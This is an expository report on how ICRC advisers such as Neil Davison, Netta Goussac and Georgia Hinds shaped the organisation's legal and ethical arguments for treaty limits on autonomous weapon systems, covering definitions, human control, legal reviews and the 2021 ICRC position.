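# The International Committee of the Red Cross advisers who shaped its work on autonomous weapons

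## The advisers, the ICRC and the law they apply

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation in Geneva that protects and assists victims of armed conflict. Founded in 1863 as a private association under Swiss law, it now has offices in more than 90 countries. Its work includes visiting detainees, tracing missing relatives and delivering medical supplies. It also works on international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who take no part in the fighting.

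For more than a decade the ICRC has studied autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which, once activated by a person, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. It wants states to conclude a treaty that prohibits some AWS and restricts the others. Much of the reasoning for that treaty appears in articles by individual advisers, above all Neil Davison, Netta Goussac and Georgia Hinds. It is harder to tell how far their ideas became ICRC policy, because the organisation publishes its positions without authors' names.

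### Why the ICRC advises and does not vote

Under the current Statutes of the ICRC (2025), one of its tasks is to spread knowledge of IHL and "to prepare any development thereof". The Statutes of the wider Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which the ICRC quotes in a paper on its role as "guardian" of IHL, use the same words. They also give the ICRC the tasks of working for the faithful application of the law and taking note of complaints about breaches. States that have joined the Geneva Conventions, the core treaties of IHL, take part in the conference that adopts the Movement's Statutes, so governments gave this role to a private institution.

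The ICRC helps prepare humanitarian law, but only states can adopt a treaty and bind themselves to it. At the United Nations the ICRC is an observer, so it can speak and circulate papers but cannot vote. In 1990, after 21 states had raised the matter, the General Assembly invited the ICRC to take part in its sessions as an observer, in a resolution that the ICRC reproduces in its online casebook. The ICRC has nonetheless been closely involved in negotiating humanitarian treaties. In *The International Committee of the Red Cross and Its Contribution*, Dörmann and Maresca attribute this to its status as promoter and guardian of IHL.

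When the ICRC assesses a weapon, it considers the danger to civilians and to fighters who are wounded or have surrendered, and whether the weapon is compatible with IHL. New technology is harder to assess because there is little evidence from the field. Davison told Byrne (2021), in *Limits on Autonomous Weapons*, that the ICRC then tries to assess the foreseeable impact, and that claims about what a new weapon will do often don't match what happens in practice. As a guardian of existing law, the ICRC also has some reason to hesitate before asking for new rules, since doing so can suggest that the old ones are inadequate. Davison says in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the ICRC does not recommend new rules lightly, and does so here to keep the existing ones from being undermined.

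### The advisers

Before joining the ICRC in 2011, Davison researched arms control at the University of Bradford and then advised on international security at the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of science. According to a biography from AMLD, a machine-learning conference, he trained as a biologist and has a PhD in peace studies. He became scientific and policy adviser, and later senior adviser, in the ICRC's Arms Unit, the part of the Legal Division that deals with weapons. He led the organisation's contribution to UN debates on AWS. His main subject is human control, meaning the type and degree of human involvement needed for an attack to follow the user's intent and legal judgement.

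Goussac is a lawyer who spent seven years advising the Australian Government on international security law. She then worked as the ICRC's regional legal adviser in the Pacific from 2014 to 2017, before moving to its Arms Unit. Her ICRC biography, *Netta Goussac*, lists new technologies of warfare and the legal review of weapons among her subjects there, and her work on legal review is the most relevant to this report. She has since left the ICRC, and a later version of the biography lists her as special counsel at Lexbridge, a law firm, and associate senior researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

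Hinds followed a similar route. According to the ICRC's profile *Georgia Hinds*, she advised the Australian Government on public international law, practised commercial law in Brisbane, Sydney and Singapore, and served as a reserve officer in the Australian Army. She worked for the ICRC in the Philippines and the Pacific before becoming a legal adviser in Geneva. She was in that post by 2024, when Swissinfo interviewed her for *'We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons'*. She writes on AWS, but her most distinctive work concerns decision support systems, which are software that analyses data or recommends actions, such as attacking a particular target, but leaves the decision to a person. This work includes her essay on military decision-making for the *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*.

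Their colleagues include Ruben Stewart, Wen Zhou and Laurent Gisel. Stewart, the ICRC's adviser on technology in warfare, is a former New Zealand Army officer. He has worked in conflict areas for more than 20 years, first as a soldier and then as a humanitarian, according to the ICRC's *Ruben Stewart*. According to the ICRC's *Wen Zhou*, Zhou was a legal adviser on weapons from 2018 to 2024, working on subjects including military AI, AWS and legal reviews, and now leads work on information and communication technology. Gisel, who has been at the ICRC since 1999, heads what is now the Arms and Conduct of Hostilities Unit. He leads the organisation's strategies on weapons, new technologies and the conduct of hostilities, according to the ICRC's *Laurent Gisel*. He still held the post on 14 October 2026, when he delivered the ICRC's *Statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee* (2026),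 the committee that handles disarmament.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. It calls these two steps the critical functions. In March 2016 it brought together 14 individual experts and representatives of 20 states to discuss autonomy in these functions, according to its report of the meeting, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

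Davison explains in his article for the ICRC how an autonomous weapon works. Its software compares what its sensors detect with a stored "target profile", such as the shape of a military vehicle or the movement of a person. A match triggers a strike. The person who activated the weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or where or when.

A gun that defends a ship against missiles shows how the definition works. Its radar detects a fast incoming object, the software compares the object's speed and course with the profile, and the gun fires if they match. In automatic mode nobody chooses that particular missile, so the gun is an AWS. It is still an AWS if a sailor is watching and can switch it off, because the sailor hasn't selected the target. If the sailor has to approve each engagement, the gun falls outside the definition because a person intervenes before it applies force.

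Loitering munitions are small armed aircraft that circle over an area before diving onto a target. Some search for the signal of an enemy radar, and these are AWS because the crew may launch one before knowing which radar will switch on. A munition of the same size is not an AWS if it sends video to an operator who picks out a tank and orders the strike.

A remotely piloted drone fails the test for the same reason, even if it can take off, hold its course and land by itself. The pilot chooses the target and fires, so a person performs both critical functions. But this is true only of the drone as its crew operates it today. Davison reports that militaries are interested in adding the autonomous use of force to armed drones, and he told Byrne that developers could in theory add autonomy to any weapon. New software could turn the drone into an AWS without changing its appearance.

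The definition is broad because it depends on what the weapon does. It doesn't require artificial intelligence, and Davison counts mines as rudimentary AWS. The ICRC also leaves out the word "lethal", which the UN talks use, so a weapon doesn't have to kill anyone to be covered. The definition therefore includes air defences that armed forces already use.

The ICRC's broad definition of autonomous weapons cannot serve as a list of illegal weapons, because it covers weapons that pose very different risks. The air defences that Davison describes fire at incoming missiles, under supervision, in places their users have tried to keep clear of civilians and civilian aircraft. The same autonomy would create a very different risk in a weapon that hunts for people in a city. In its paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC states that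 its aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons". The definition establishes which weapons states should discuss, but states must still decide which to prohibit, a harder question left entirely to the rules that follow.

### The rules an attacker must apply

Three rules of IHL come up in almost every argument about AWS. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions in attack oblige those who plan and carry out an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians, including cancelling or suspending the attack if the situation changes.

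None of the three can be settled permanently by examining a weapon in a laboratory. A truck may be a military objective in the morning and an ambulance in the afternoon, and the number of civilians around it may change within minutes. Davison argued in the interview with Byrne that these judgements depend on the circumstances of a specific attack, whereas the user of an AWS makes a more general decision and then lets the weapon trigger itself.

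The Martens Clause, which first appeared in the Hague Conventions at the end of the nineteenth century, provides that where treaties do not cover a case, people remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Lawyers disagree about how much legal force it has on its own. Some read it only as a guide to interpreting other rules, while others think it could count against a weapon that no treaty mentions. For the ICRC, the clause is where, in Davison's words, "ethics meets the law". L'Osservatorio, in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, reports that the ICRC used the clause to frame a meeting on whether weapons may take life-and-death decisions.

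A further duty applies long before any attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether IHL or other international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts this legal review itself, and the article does not create an outside body to inspect the result or require the state to publish it. In a 2019 post, Goussac asks how such a review can work when the weapon relies on AI.

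### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

States have discussed AWS since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has general provisions that apply to five separate protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. The ICRC often cites the protocol prohibiting blinding laser weapons because states agreed to it before such lasers had come into wide use. The treaty the ICRC wants on AWS could become another protocol.

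After informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, states set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite the name, its members are government delegations. The group cannot adopt a treaty. It reports to the states that have joined the CCW, which decide what to do next. The chair drew up a "rolling text", a draft of possible rules that changed as the discussions went on. Before the group's final session, which opened on 31 August 2026, the ICRC (2026) submitted a working paper that went through the draft, defended its existing elements and proposed additions.

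Decisions in the CCW require consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an agreement by objecting (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night of the Review Conference in November 2026. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol. By two in the morning the draft proposed only to "negotiate" an "instrument", and Russia reportedly objected even to that verb. An hour and a half later "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for new law, and blames both Russia and the United States. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement". The ICRC (2026)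 regretted that the conference had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough to adopt a proposal. The ICRC has no vote there, and its advisers therefore gain most from wording that reluctant governments can accept.

### Signed, joint and unsigned texts

The advisers' ideas reached the public in several forms, which differ in what they reveal about any one person's influence. A signed article presents only its author's views. Examples are Davison's April 2018 post on the ethical basis for human control, listed on the ICRC's *Neil Davison* page, and Stewart (2025), in *The shifting battlefield*. Such an article proves that its author held and defended an argument by a certain date, but not that the author thought of it first, since an adviser may be explaining a view that colleagues had already settled. The ICRC also uses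 its blog to argue for its own position. A month before the Review Conference, it published *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026), which calls on states to establish rules on AWS.

Interviews need more care because the adviser usually speaks for the organisation. In a March 2021 interview with Byrne, Davison said "we" throughout and called for "internationally agreed limits". He described the dispute between states that wanted binding rules and states that preferred policy standards, but took no side. Later that year the ICRC adopted a position in favour of binding rules, and his subsequent article plainly recommends them. The change shows when the official position moved, but it is very little evidence of what Davison privately thought in March.

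Reports written with outside institutes list several authors. The main one here is the 2020 report on limits to autonomy, which the ICRC produced with SIPRI and which names both Davison and Goussac as authors. Their byline links them to specific proposals more firmly than an unsigned paper could, but it does not show how to divide the credit between the two of them or between the ICRC and SIPRI.

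The evidence for ICRC policy comes from unsigned papers, including its 2021 position on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), its working papers for the CCW, and the chapter of "legal views" on new technologies in a longer ICRC report on armed conflict. Some are more tentative than others. In an early paper for the CCW, the ICRC wrote that views on AWS, its own included, "continue to evolve". These texts show what the organisation was ready to tell governments, but more than one person worked on them and they don't show who drafted what. Kathleen Lawand headed the Arms Unit from 2012 to 2020 and, according to GCSP's *Ms Kathleen Lawand*, oversaw the development of the ICRC's legal and policy positions in those years. Davison's 2018 post and Goussac's 2019 post both date from her tenure.

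An adviser's influence therefore has to be inferred from dates and wording. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence, because colleagues in one unit use similar language. Better evidence is a distinctive argument or classification that appears first under an adviser's name and later in an unsigned paper. Even then, the adviser may have persuaded the ICRC, or may have been the first to publish what the unit had worked out together.

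## Why a person must control an attack: the legal and ethical arguments

Davison published a legal case for human control under his own name in November 2017, the month the Group of Governmental Experts first met. It is a chapter in a volume on lethal autonomous weapons from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017). The chapter shows how the argument works, but it is poor evidence that Davison invented it, because he wrote that he was drawing on documents the ICRC had already published, including its 2016 paper for the CCW.

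### The argument from the rules on attacks

Davison begins with the legal duties of the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack. They must obey the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, and answer for breaking them. Applying these rules also requires them to make a judgement about the particular attack.

Davison then argues that people cannot transfer these duties, or accountability for them, to a machine, a computer program or a weapon. This claim is about legal status, so it would hold however capable the machine became. Even a program that classified vehicles more accurately than a gunner would have no legal obligations and could not be tried in court.

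He concludes that both the weapon and the way it is used must allow its users to make the judgements the law requires. An operator may still activate a weapon that selects its own targets, provided the operator knows enough about what it will do to judge the attack.

The argument is weakest on what counts as "a particular attack". The user of an AWS judges once, at activation, and the weapon may then strike several times. A general judgement at the start might be enough if the whole operation counts as one attack, but it often won't be if each strike counts separately. Bruun, a researcher at SIPRI, asked on the ICRC's blog (2021) whether IHL gives clear enough guidance on how people and machines may share such decisions, and argued that states may need to clarify it. SIPRI's *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2023), which Goussac wrote with Bruun and Marta Bo, describes the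 application of the rules to AWS as in some respects "unclear or disputed". Davison's argument that the law requires some human control is therefore stronger than any conclusion he could draw from it about how much. He left the amount for states to settle.

### Three stages of control

In Davison's account, people can exercise control while they develop a weapon, when they activate it and while it operates.

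During development, engineers design and test the weapon, and the armed force writes instructions that limit its use. Davison's example is an "active protection" system, which shoots down rockets heading for the vehicle that carries it. Engineers must test it in the circumstances in which troops will use it, and the instructions must confine it to situations where its effects are predictable. The developers must also decide how a person will supervise the system and switch it off.

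At activation, a commander or operator decides to use the weapon, either in one attack or against a general threat for a set period. That person needs to understand how the weapon works and what surrounds it, especially any civilians. Some limits can still be adjusted at this point, such as the task, the type of target, the munition, the area and the duration.

Once the weapon is operating, control means supervision. An operator who can see the target area and has a two-way link to the weapon can change its targeting criteria or cancel an attack. Some weapons that defend against rockets and mortar rounds let the operator check the projectile on a screen before the weapon attacks it. Davison requires supervision only where testing and the earlier limits are not enough to keep the attack lawful, so a tightly confined weapon may need less of it.

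### Predictability and reliability

Control before launch works only if the user can foresee what the weapon will do. Davison defines predictability as knowledge of how a weapon will function in any given circumstances of use and what effects it will have. He defines reliability as knowledge of how consistently the weapon will function as intended, without failures. He took both definitions from the report of the ICRC's 2016 expert meeting.

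A well-made landmine is reliable because it explodes almost every time something heavy enough presses on it. But the soldier who laid it can't predict who will step on it, or in which year. A better fuse would make the mine more reliable without helping the soldier predict either.

Someone who uses an autonomous weapon has to judge an attack earlier than someone aiming a gun would. Davison therefore wants the legal review of such a weapon to require very high confidence that it is predictable and reliable.

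### When a commander can no longer judge proportionality

Davison compares two weapons. The first is a missile-defence system that stays in one place, performs a single task against one type of target, runs for a limited time and has a supervisor who can intervene. The commander can work out most of what proportionality requires before switching it on. The targets will be incoming missiles, and the military advantage is stopping them. The danger to civilians comes mainly from debris and stray shots over an area the commander knows. If an airliner approaches, the operator can suspend fire. Davison thinks a reviewer may find such a system predictable enough.

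The other weapon searches a wide area for a long time, without supervision or a communication link. Suppose a commander sends an armed aircraft to look for armoured vehicles in a valley for six hours. Striking a vehicle might harm no civilians if it is in an empty field, but kill dozens if it is beside a crowded market. The commander can estimate the harm in either case, but can't tell which will happen, because that depends on where the aircraft finds a match and who is nearby then.

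The commander can judge proportionality in advance only if the judgement would be the same wherever and whenever the weapon might strike. If some of the possible strikes would be lawful and others unlawful, and neither the software nor the commander's limits can separate them, the judgement made at launch no longer covers the attack. A communication link could solve this by letting an operator look at the vehicle and its surroundings before the strike. Without one, the commander can no longer judge the attack once the weapon is launched, hours before anything goes wrong.

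Davison writes more cautiously that such a weapon "raises questions" about whether its users can apply the rules, and he sets no maximum duration or area. No single limit would work, since six hours over empty sea may be less dangerous than ten minutes over a town. He does add that software which sets its own goals or adapts during use would arguably be unpredictable by nature.

### Who answers for a violation

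If nobody knew what a weapon would hit, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible for the result. Lawyers call this the accountability gap. Davison sees little difficulty in holding states responsible. A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces whatever weapon they use, and would also be responsible for using an autonomous weapon system that it had not adequately tested or reviewed.

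The problem lies in criminal law, where a conviction for a serious violation may require proof of knowledge or intent. A programmer may not know where troops will use the weapon, and a commander may not know when or where it will strike. Davison would still hold a programmer liable for deliberately making a weapon break the law, and a commander liable for activating one that cannot function lawfully in its surroundings. A commander who activates a weapon without being able to predict its effects may also be guilty if a court finds the decision reckless. Manufacturers might have to answer for faults under product liability law.

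This leaves a narrower gap than the term suggests, because a court may punish a commander for knowingly taking the risk of using an unpredictable weapon. The case is harder when the weapon passed its tests and everyone acted reasonably, but it still killed people it should not have. Other weapons also cause accidents, but the user of an AWS knows less about each strike. Five years after the chapter, SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) still found that the policy debate had paid little attention to how anyone would be held responsible in practice.

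### What a legal review can catch

A state can stop an unlawful weapon at the review stage. In her 2019 post for the ICRC, Goussac describes these reviews as a safety net. A reviewer can reject a weapon that a treaty prohibits or that strikes indiscriminately. The reviewer should also ask whether the design would prevent a commander from making the judgements IHL requires. If it would, the reviewer can refuse approval or impose conditions that reduce the weapon's autonomy. Goussac considers an AI weapon beyond human control inherently unlawful. Where no existing rule covers a weapon, she thinks the reviewer should apply the principles in the Martens Clause.

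Learning software makes this work much harder. If a weapon keeps learning after activation, the weapon that attacks is no longer the one the reviewer approved, and Goussac writes that the review would in effect lapse on deployment. A footnote in an ICRC report that Davison prepared a year earlier makes the same point and cites the 2016 expert meeting, so the idea was circulating in the Arms Unit before either of them put their name to it.

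Software that stops learning before deployment is also difficult to test. Its training data may contain biases or mistaken assumptions about where troops will use it. Testers cannot simulate every environment, and they often can't explain how the software gets from an input to an output. So a good test result is a weak guide to how it will behave in slightly different conditions. Goussac expected states to need new testing standards.

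Goussac also gives reasons to doubt that weapon reviews are enough. One is that few states carry them out. More than 100 states had developed or acquired weapons in the previous year, but fewer than 20 were known to have a formal review procedure. A more basic problem is that IHL does not make clear how predictable a weapon must be, and states have not agreed how much human control the law requires. Two conscientious reviewers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. She writes that reviews cannot replace internationally agreed limits on autonomy.

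### Goussac's later work on reviews and industry

At SIPRI, Goussac continued to work on how to conduct legal reviews of AI. A 2021 report she wrote with Boulanin and Bruun has a chapter on legal reviews and legal advice. In *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025), she and Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, suggested ways for states to adapt the usual procedure to AI.

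Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, examined how armed forces buy such systems. Article 36 binds only the states that have joined the protocol. It covers "new" weapons, means and methods of warfare, but the protocol defines none of these terms. Armed forces increasingly buy a basic version of a system and improve it in service. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for instance, now aims to deliver digital programmes this way within three years. Without definitions, it is unclear which update turns such a system into a new weapon. Some military AI may never count as a weapon, in which case Article 36 would not apply to it.

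Goussac and Boulanin conclude that a state must be able to test a supplier's claims independently, using its own experts or outsiders it trusts. They presented their report on 3 March 2026 at an event SIPRI held with Canada's defence department at the CCW talks in Geneva.

By then many states had accepted that designers of military AI must take IHL into account from the start, an approach known as "lawful by design". Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, agree with the aim but warn against leaving the work to companies. Designers make choices with legal consequences, such as setting the confidence threshold for classifying something as a target. Yet Bruun and Goussac found that expertise in IHL was largely absent from the websites and recruitment pages of firms including Anduril, Palantir, Helsing, Anthropic and Lockheed Martin. This is weak evidence of what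 the firms' lawyers know, but it suggests that customers have not been asking for such expertise.

Their more important objection is that compliance also depends on how and where people use a system. Software with lawful limits built in can still contribute to a violation if troops take it into surroundings it was not designed for, or don't understand what it can do. And the duty to respect IHL rests primarily with states, whatever a supplier has promised. This closely follows Davison's 2017 argument that a machine cannot take over the duty, but applies it to the company.

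Goussac and Liivoja (2026) judge legal reviews "Essential but Insufficient" in the subtitle of *Legal Reviews of Military AI*. Buchan (2026), a professor of international law at the University of Reading, is more hopeful and argues that reviews, properly understood, can inform commanders how to use complex technologies such as AI lawfully. Goussac had partly allowed for this in 2019, when she described reviews as a basis for limits on a weapon's use. But reviewers can only pass on what testing has revealed, so her doubts about testing also apply to the advice they give commanders.

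### The ethical argument

On 28 and 29 August 2017 the ICRC held a meeting in Geneva on whether using an AWS could be wrong even if it were lawful. The 14 outside participants included the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Alexander Leveringhaus, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch. Lawand and Davison were among the ICRC staff present. Davison prepared the ICRC's report, *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, which gives the organisation's conclusions, not necessarily those of the participants. He also set out the argument in a signed post for the ICRC in April 2018.

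The argument rests first on human agency, meaning that a person decides to use force and intends the result. Someone firing an ordinary weapon chooses a particular vehicle at a particular place and time, whereas someone activating an autonomous weapon chooses a description of a vehicle, an area of several square kilometres and a period of minutes or hours. Davison holds that the user's intent must be closely enough connected to the specific attack that follows, and that it isn't enough for people to have built the weapon and switched it on.

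Without that connection, moral responsibility weakens. After a strike, an investigator could explain that the people killed matched the target profile, but that wouldn't explain why anyone thought it right to kill them in those circumstances. A soldier who sees a lawful target can still hold fire out of mercy, or because the death would achieve nothing, whereas an AWS attacks when the profile matches.

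The third concern is dignity, which involves how a person dies as well as whether they die. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued that letting a machine decide when to use force reduces people to "zeros and ones". On this view, an attack can wrong a combatant even if it is lawful and perfectly accurate, so making the weapon more predictable would not remove the objection.

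These concerns are strongest when the weapon targets people, who have dignity and are owed a reason for being attacked, unlike an incoming missile. People also change status in ways a sensor may miss, for example by surrendering. In its report, the ICRC suggested that ethics might rule out anti-personnel AWS, and might even limit weapons aimed at objects where people are at risk.

The report also cites opinion polls as a possible sign of the public conscience. In a 2017 Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries, 56% opposed AWS and 24% supported them. An earlier survey found 81% against AWS but only 53% against remotely controlled drones, which suggests that many respondents objected to autonomy itself. The report concedes that public opinion is not the same as public conscience, and that respondents may have understood the term differently.

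Neither the ICRC's report nor Davison's post specifies how close the connection between intent and attack must be. Davison accepts that some autonomy is compatible with that connection, yet the user of any AWS is unsure exactly what it will strike. Artillery crews don't know whom they will kill either. The report offers a partial answer, since a crew at least chooses a specific group of targets in a known place, but that makes the difference one of degree.

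### Invisible violations of dignity

Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, answered the ICRC's report in December 2018 with *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge. He predicts that armed forces will prefer weapons that can run either autonomously or under remote control. When such a weapon kills someone, he argues, an outside observer usually won't be able to tell which mode it was in, so only the person who set the mode will know whether the killing violated the victim's dignity.

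Baker admits that a hidden violation is still a violation, just as an undetected voyeur still invades someone's privacy. But he objects that the laws of war aim to reduce physical suffering, and that self-interested states are unlikely to obey a rule against a harm nobody can see. He also finds no convincing explanation of how autonomous weapons offend dignity in a way other weapons do not.

Davison's two texts appeared eight months before Baker's article and do not discuss invisible violations. The problem Baker describes is mainly one of enforcement and affects any rule on AWS, including one based wholly on protecting civilians. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, had noted in the UNODA volume that states may struggle to check compliance if a permitted weapon differs from a prohibited one only in its software. Baker's doubt about what makes AWS special is a stronger objection to the dignity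 argument, which depends on the difference of degree that Davison left undefined.

### Could machines comply better?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues instead in a chapter of the same UN volume that robots may one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. It also need not share the human habit of fitting new information to existing expectations, which Arkin considers one probable reason the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

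Arkin built a prototype he calls an "ethical governor". It checks a proposed attack against prohibitions in IHL and the military's rules of engagement, and requires a human commander's instruction before permitting the attack. He acknowledges that legal and ethical rules are abstract and sometimes conflict. In 2017 he thought the technology was probably a decade or two from use in war.

The ICRC's report cites Arkin and replies that autonomy does not guarantee precision, which depends on a weapon's design and on how people use it. The report adds that evidence for lower risks to civilians was lacking, and that any benefit would vary with the context, while the loss of dignity would not. In their 2026 post, Bruun and Goussac mention the ethical governor as one way of building law into a machine, but they argue that design alone cannot ensure compliance.

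These replies do not fully answer the objection. Suppose trials showed that an AWS killed far fewer civilians than soldiers did in the same task. Davison could still insist that the legal duty belongs to the commander, not the machine, but the commander could answer that a person fulfils the duty to take precautions by choosing the safer weapon. Davison's legal argument would then support strict conditions on where and how to use the weapon, but would give no reason to refuse it. Only the ethical argument would give such a reason, and neither of Davison's 2018 texts defends accepting more civilian deaths for the sake of human agency, as that refusal would require.

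### Could anyone really control such a weapon?

*The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog by a writer who shares the organisation's worries, questions whether people can exercise the control that Davison requires. The post does not represent the ICRC's official position. People working with computers tend to accept the machine's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. The software can use only what its makers could turn into data, and its reasoning may be unintelligible even to them. Speed is the main attraction of these weapons, and some defensive systems already detect, evaluate and fire within seconds, which may leave a supervisor no time to think.

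The ICRC's ethics report describes the tendency to trust machines too much and says that operators may shift moral responsibility onto them. It proposes that operators have continuous awareness of the situation, a two-way communication link and enough time to respond. It also acknowledges that with very fast weapons, a supervisor may be able to prevent only the next mistake. The report does not explain how an operator could have enough time when the weapon is designed to act faster than people can.

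The criticism weakens the case for relying on supervision during an attack, so more of the control has to come from decisions made before launch about what the weapon may target, where and for how long. It does not support having fewer limits, because Davison's premises and Goussac's both imply that using a weapon nobody can control is unlawful.

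## From human control to proposed treaty rules

Commanders and engineers cannot apply "human control" without knowing what it requires of a particular weapon. In June 2019 SIPRI and the ICRC brought nearly 30 specialists to Stockholm to discuss this. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) then grouped the requirements into three kinds of limit in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. They built the report around control because the question of how people control a weapon applies to any weapon, while rules based on a definition of the technology soon go out of date.

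### Three kinds of limit

Some limits apply to the weapon's task, the types of target it may strike, how long and over what area it operates, and how much damage it can do. People must also be able to deactivate it, or it must fail safely. Other limits apply to the environment. An armed force may use the weapon only where there are no civilians, or may keep civilians out while it is active. The remaining limits concern an operator's ability to supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary. Boulanin and colleagues hold that the law requires enough control for the user to be reasonably certain of an attack's effects and able to limit them. Ethical concerns may require more control, especially if the weapon targets people.

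Davison had already examined supervision in the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a technical paper he prepared after a meeting with robotics and AI experts. Supervisors need situational awareness, enough time to intervene and a means of doing so, such as a communication link. Even then, supervision is "not a panacea", because operators may trust the machine too much or lose track of events. Civilian standards for industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars require predictability and limits on where and how the machine operates, as well as supervision.

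A loitering munition that attacks radars shows how the limits work together. A commander who wants to destroy the mobile radars that guide an enemy's air defences could load a target profile containing the signal of one type of military radar, so that the munition ignores the radar at a civilian airport. The munition may search an area ten kilometres by ten for 30 minutes. It carries a small warhead and disarms itself if it finds nothing.

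Those settings make it likely that the munition will hit a military radar, but they don't protect a clinic beside it. The commander can reduce that danger by restricting where the munition is used, launching it only over desert that recent surveillance has shown to be empty. To supervise the munition and respond to changes after launch, the operator needs a picture of the ground around the radar, a pause between detection and the dive, and a link that can carry an order to abort.

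Human supervision of an autonomous weapon depends on a communications link, which an enemy can jam. The ICRC (2021) noted that armed forces want these weapons partly because they can continue an attack when this happens. A commander who expects jamming cannot count on supervision, and would have to compensate by restricting the weapon to a smaller area, a shorter flight or a less populated area.

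Even with every limit in place, the commander doesn't know which radar the munition will strike. In the technical paper, the ICRC distinguishes knowing how a system carries out its task from knowing the outcome. The munition may run on simple rules that any engineer can follow, so only the outcome is uncertain. Machine learning can make the process unpredictable as well, and limits on time and area don't solve that problem.

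### The position of May 2021

Since 2015 the ICRC had asked states for internationally agreed limits, but it had not said whether these should be law, policy standards or shared practice. Boulanin and colleagues also left this open. On 12 May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states adopt legally binding rules to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict all others.

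The ban on unpredictable AWS would cover weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. The ICRC argued that such weapons already violate the rule against indiscriminate weapons. A user who cannot foresee what will set off a strike cannot limit its effects, and nobody could explain afterwards why the weapon hit a particular person. A treaty would make clear which weapons the existing rule covers. But the ICRC accepts that every AWS is unpredictable to some degree, so the ban's scope depends on what "sufficiently" means. It gave no threshold but offered to discuss with states exactly what the ban should cover.

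The ICRC gave ethical and legal reasons for its proposed ban on anti-personnel AWS. The ethical reasons were the concerns about agency, responsibility and dignity that Davison had set out in 2018. The legal reason was that a person's protection depends on conduct and intent, and can change between launch and strike. People surrender, react to wounds and take part in fighting in too many ways for a stored profile to cover. The ICRC found it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines provided a precedent, and the ICRC knew of no anti-personnel AWS in use other than mines.

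The ICRC proposed four restrictions on the remaining AWS:

- Limits on targets, for instance to "military objectives by nature", which are military in themselves, such as warships and military radars. An ordinary vehicle is a target only while the enemy is using it for military action, and that use may end before the weapon arrives.
- Limits on duration, area and number of strikes, so that the user can judge the attack in advance and less can change before a strike.
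- Limits on situations of use, for instance to places without civilians, such as the high seas far from shipping lanes or a fenced military compound.
- Human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

Armed forces already observed most of these limits. The ICRC had cited a SIPRI survey that found 49 existing weapon systems that met its definition of AWS. Most of these weapons defended ships, bases or vehicles for short periods under supervision. The ICRC was therefore asking states to turn existing practice into law before armed forces abandoned it.

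The ICRC also responded to the claim that machines might comply with the law better than soldiers. It argued that, because people use both autonomous and other weapons, the right comparison is between people who choose each target and people who activate an autonomous weapon system (AWS) without knowing what it will strike. It concluded that AWS make precision worse. This comparison is better than one between machines and soldiers, but the ICRC based its conclusion on how AWS work rather than on casualty figures, so field evidence could still count against that conclusion.

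### How "perhaps" became a ban

The ICRC's 2018 ethics report concluded that ethical concerns might lead to severe limits, "perhaps precluding" anti-personnel autonomous weapons, but it did not recommend a ban. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues wrote only that ethics "may demand" additional constraints.

The 2021 background paper quotes the "perhaps" passage in a footnote, along with a sentence from the 2020 report saying that ethical concerns "appear to be heightened" when AWS target people. The ICRC used both quotations to support its view that the concerns are most acute for weapons that target people. It then added the legal argument about people whose status changes, and recommended the ban on both grounds. The footnote shows where the ethical argument came from, but not why the ICRC decided in 2021 that it was strong enough for a ban.

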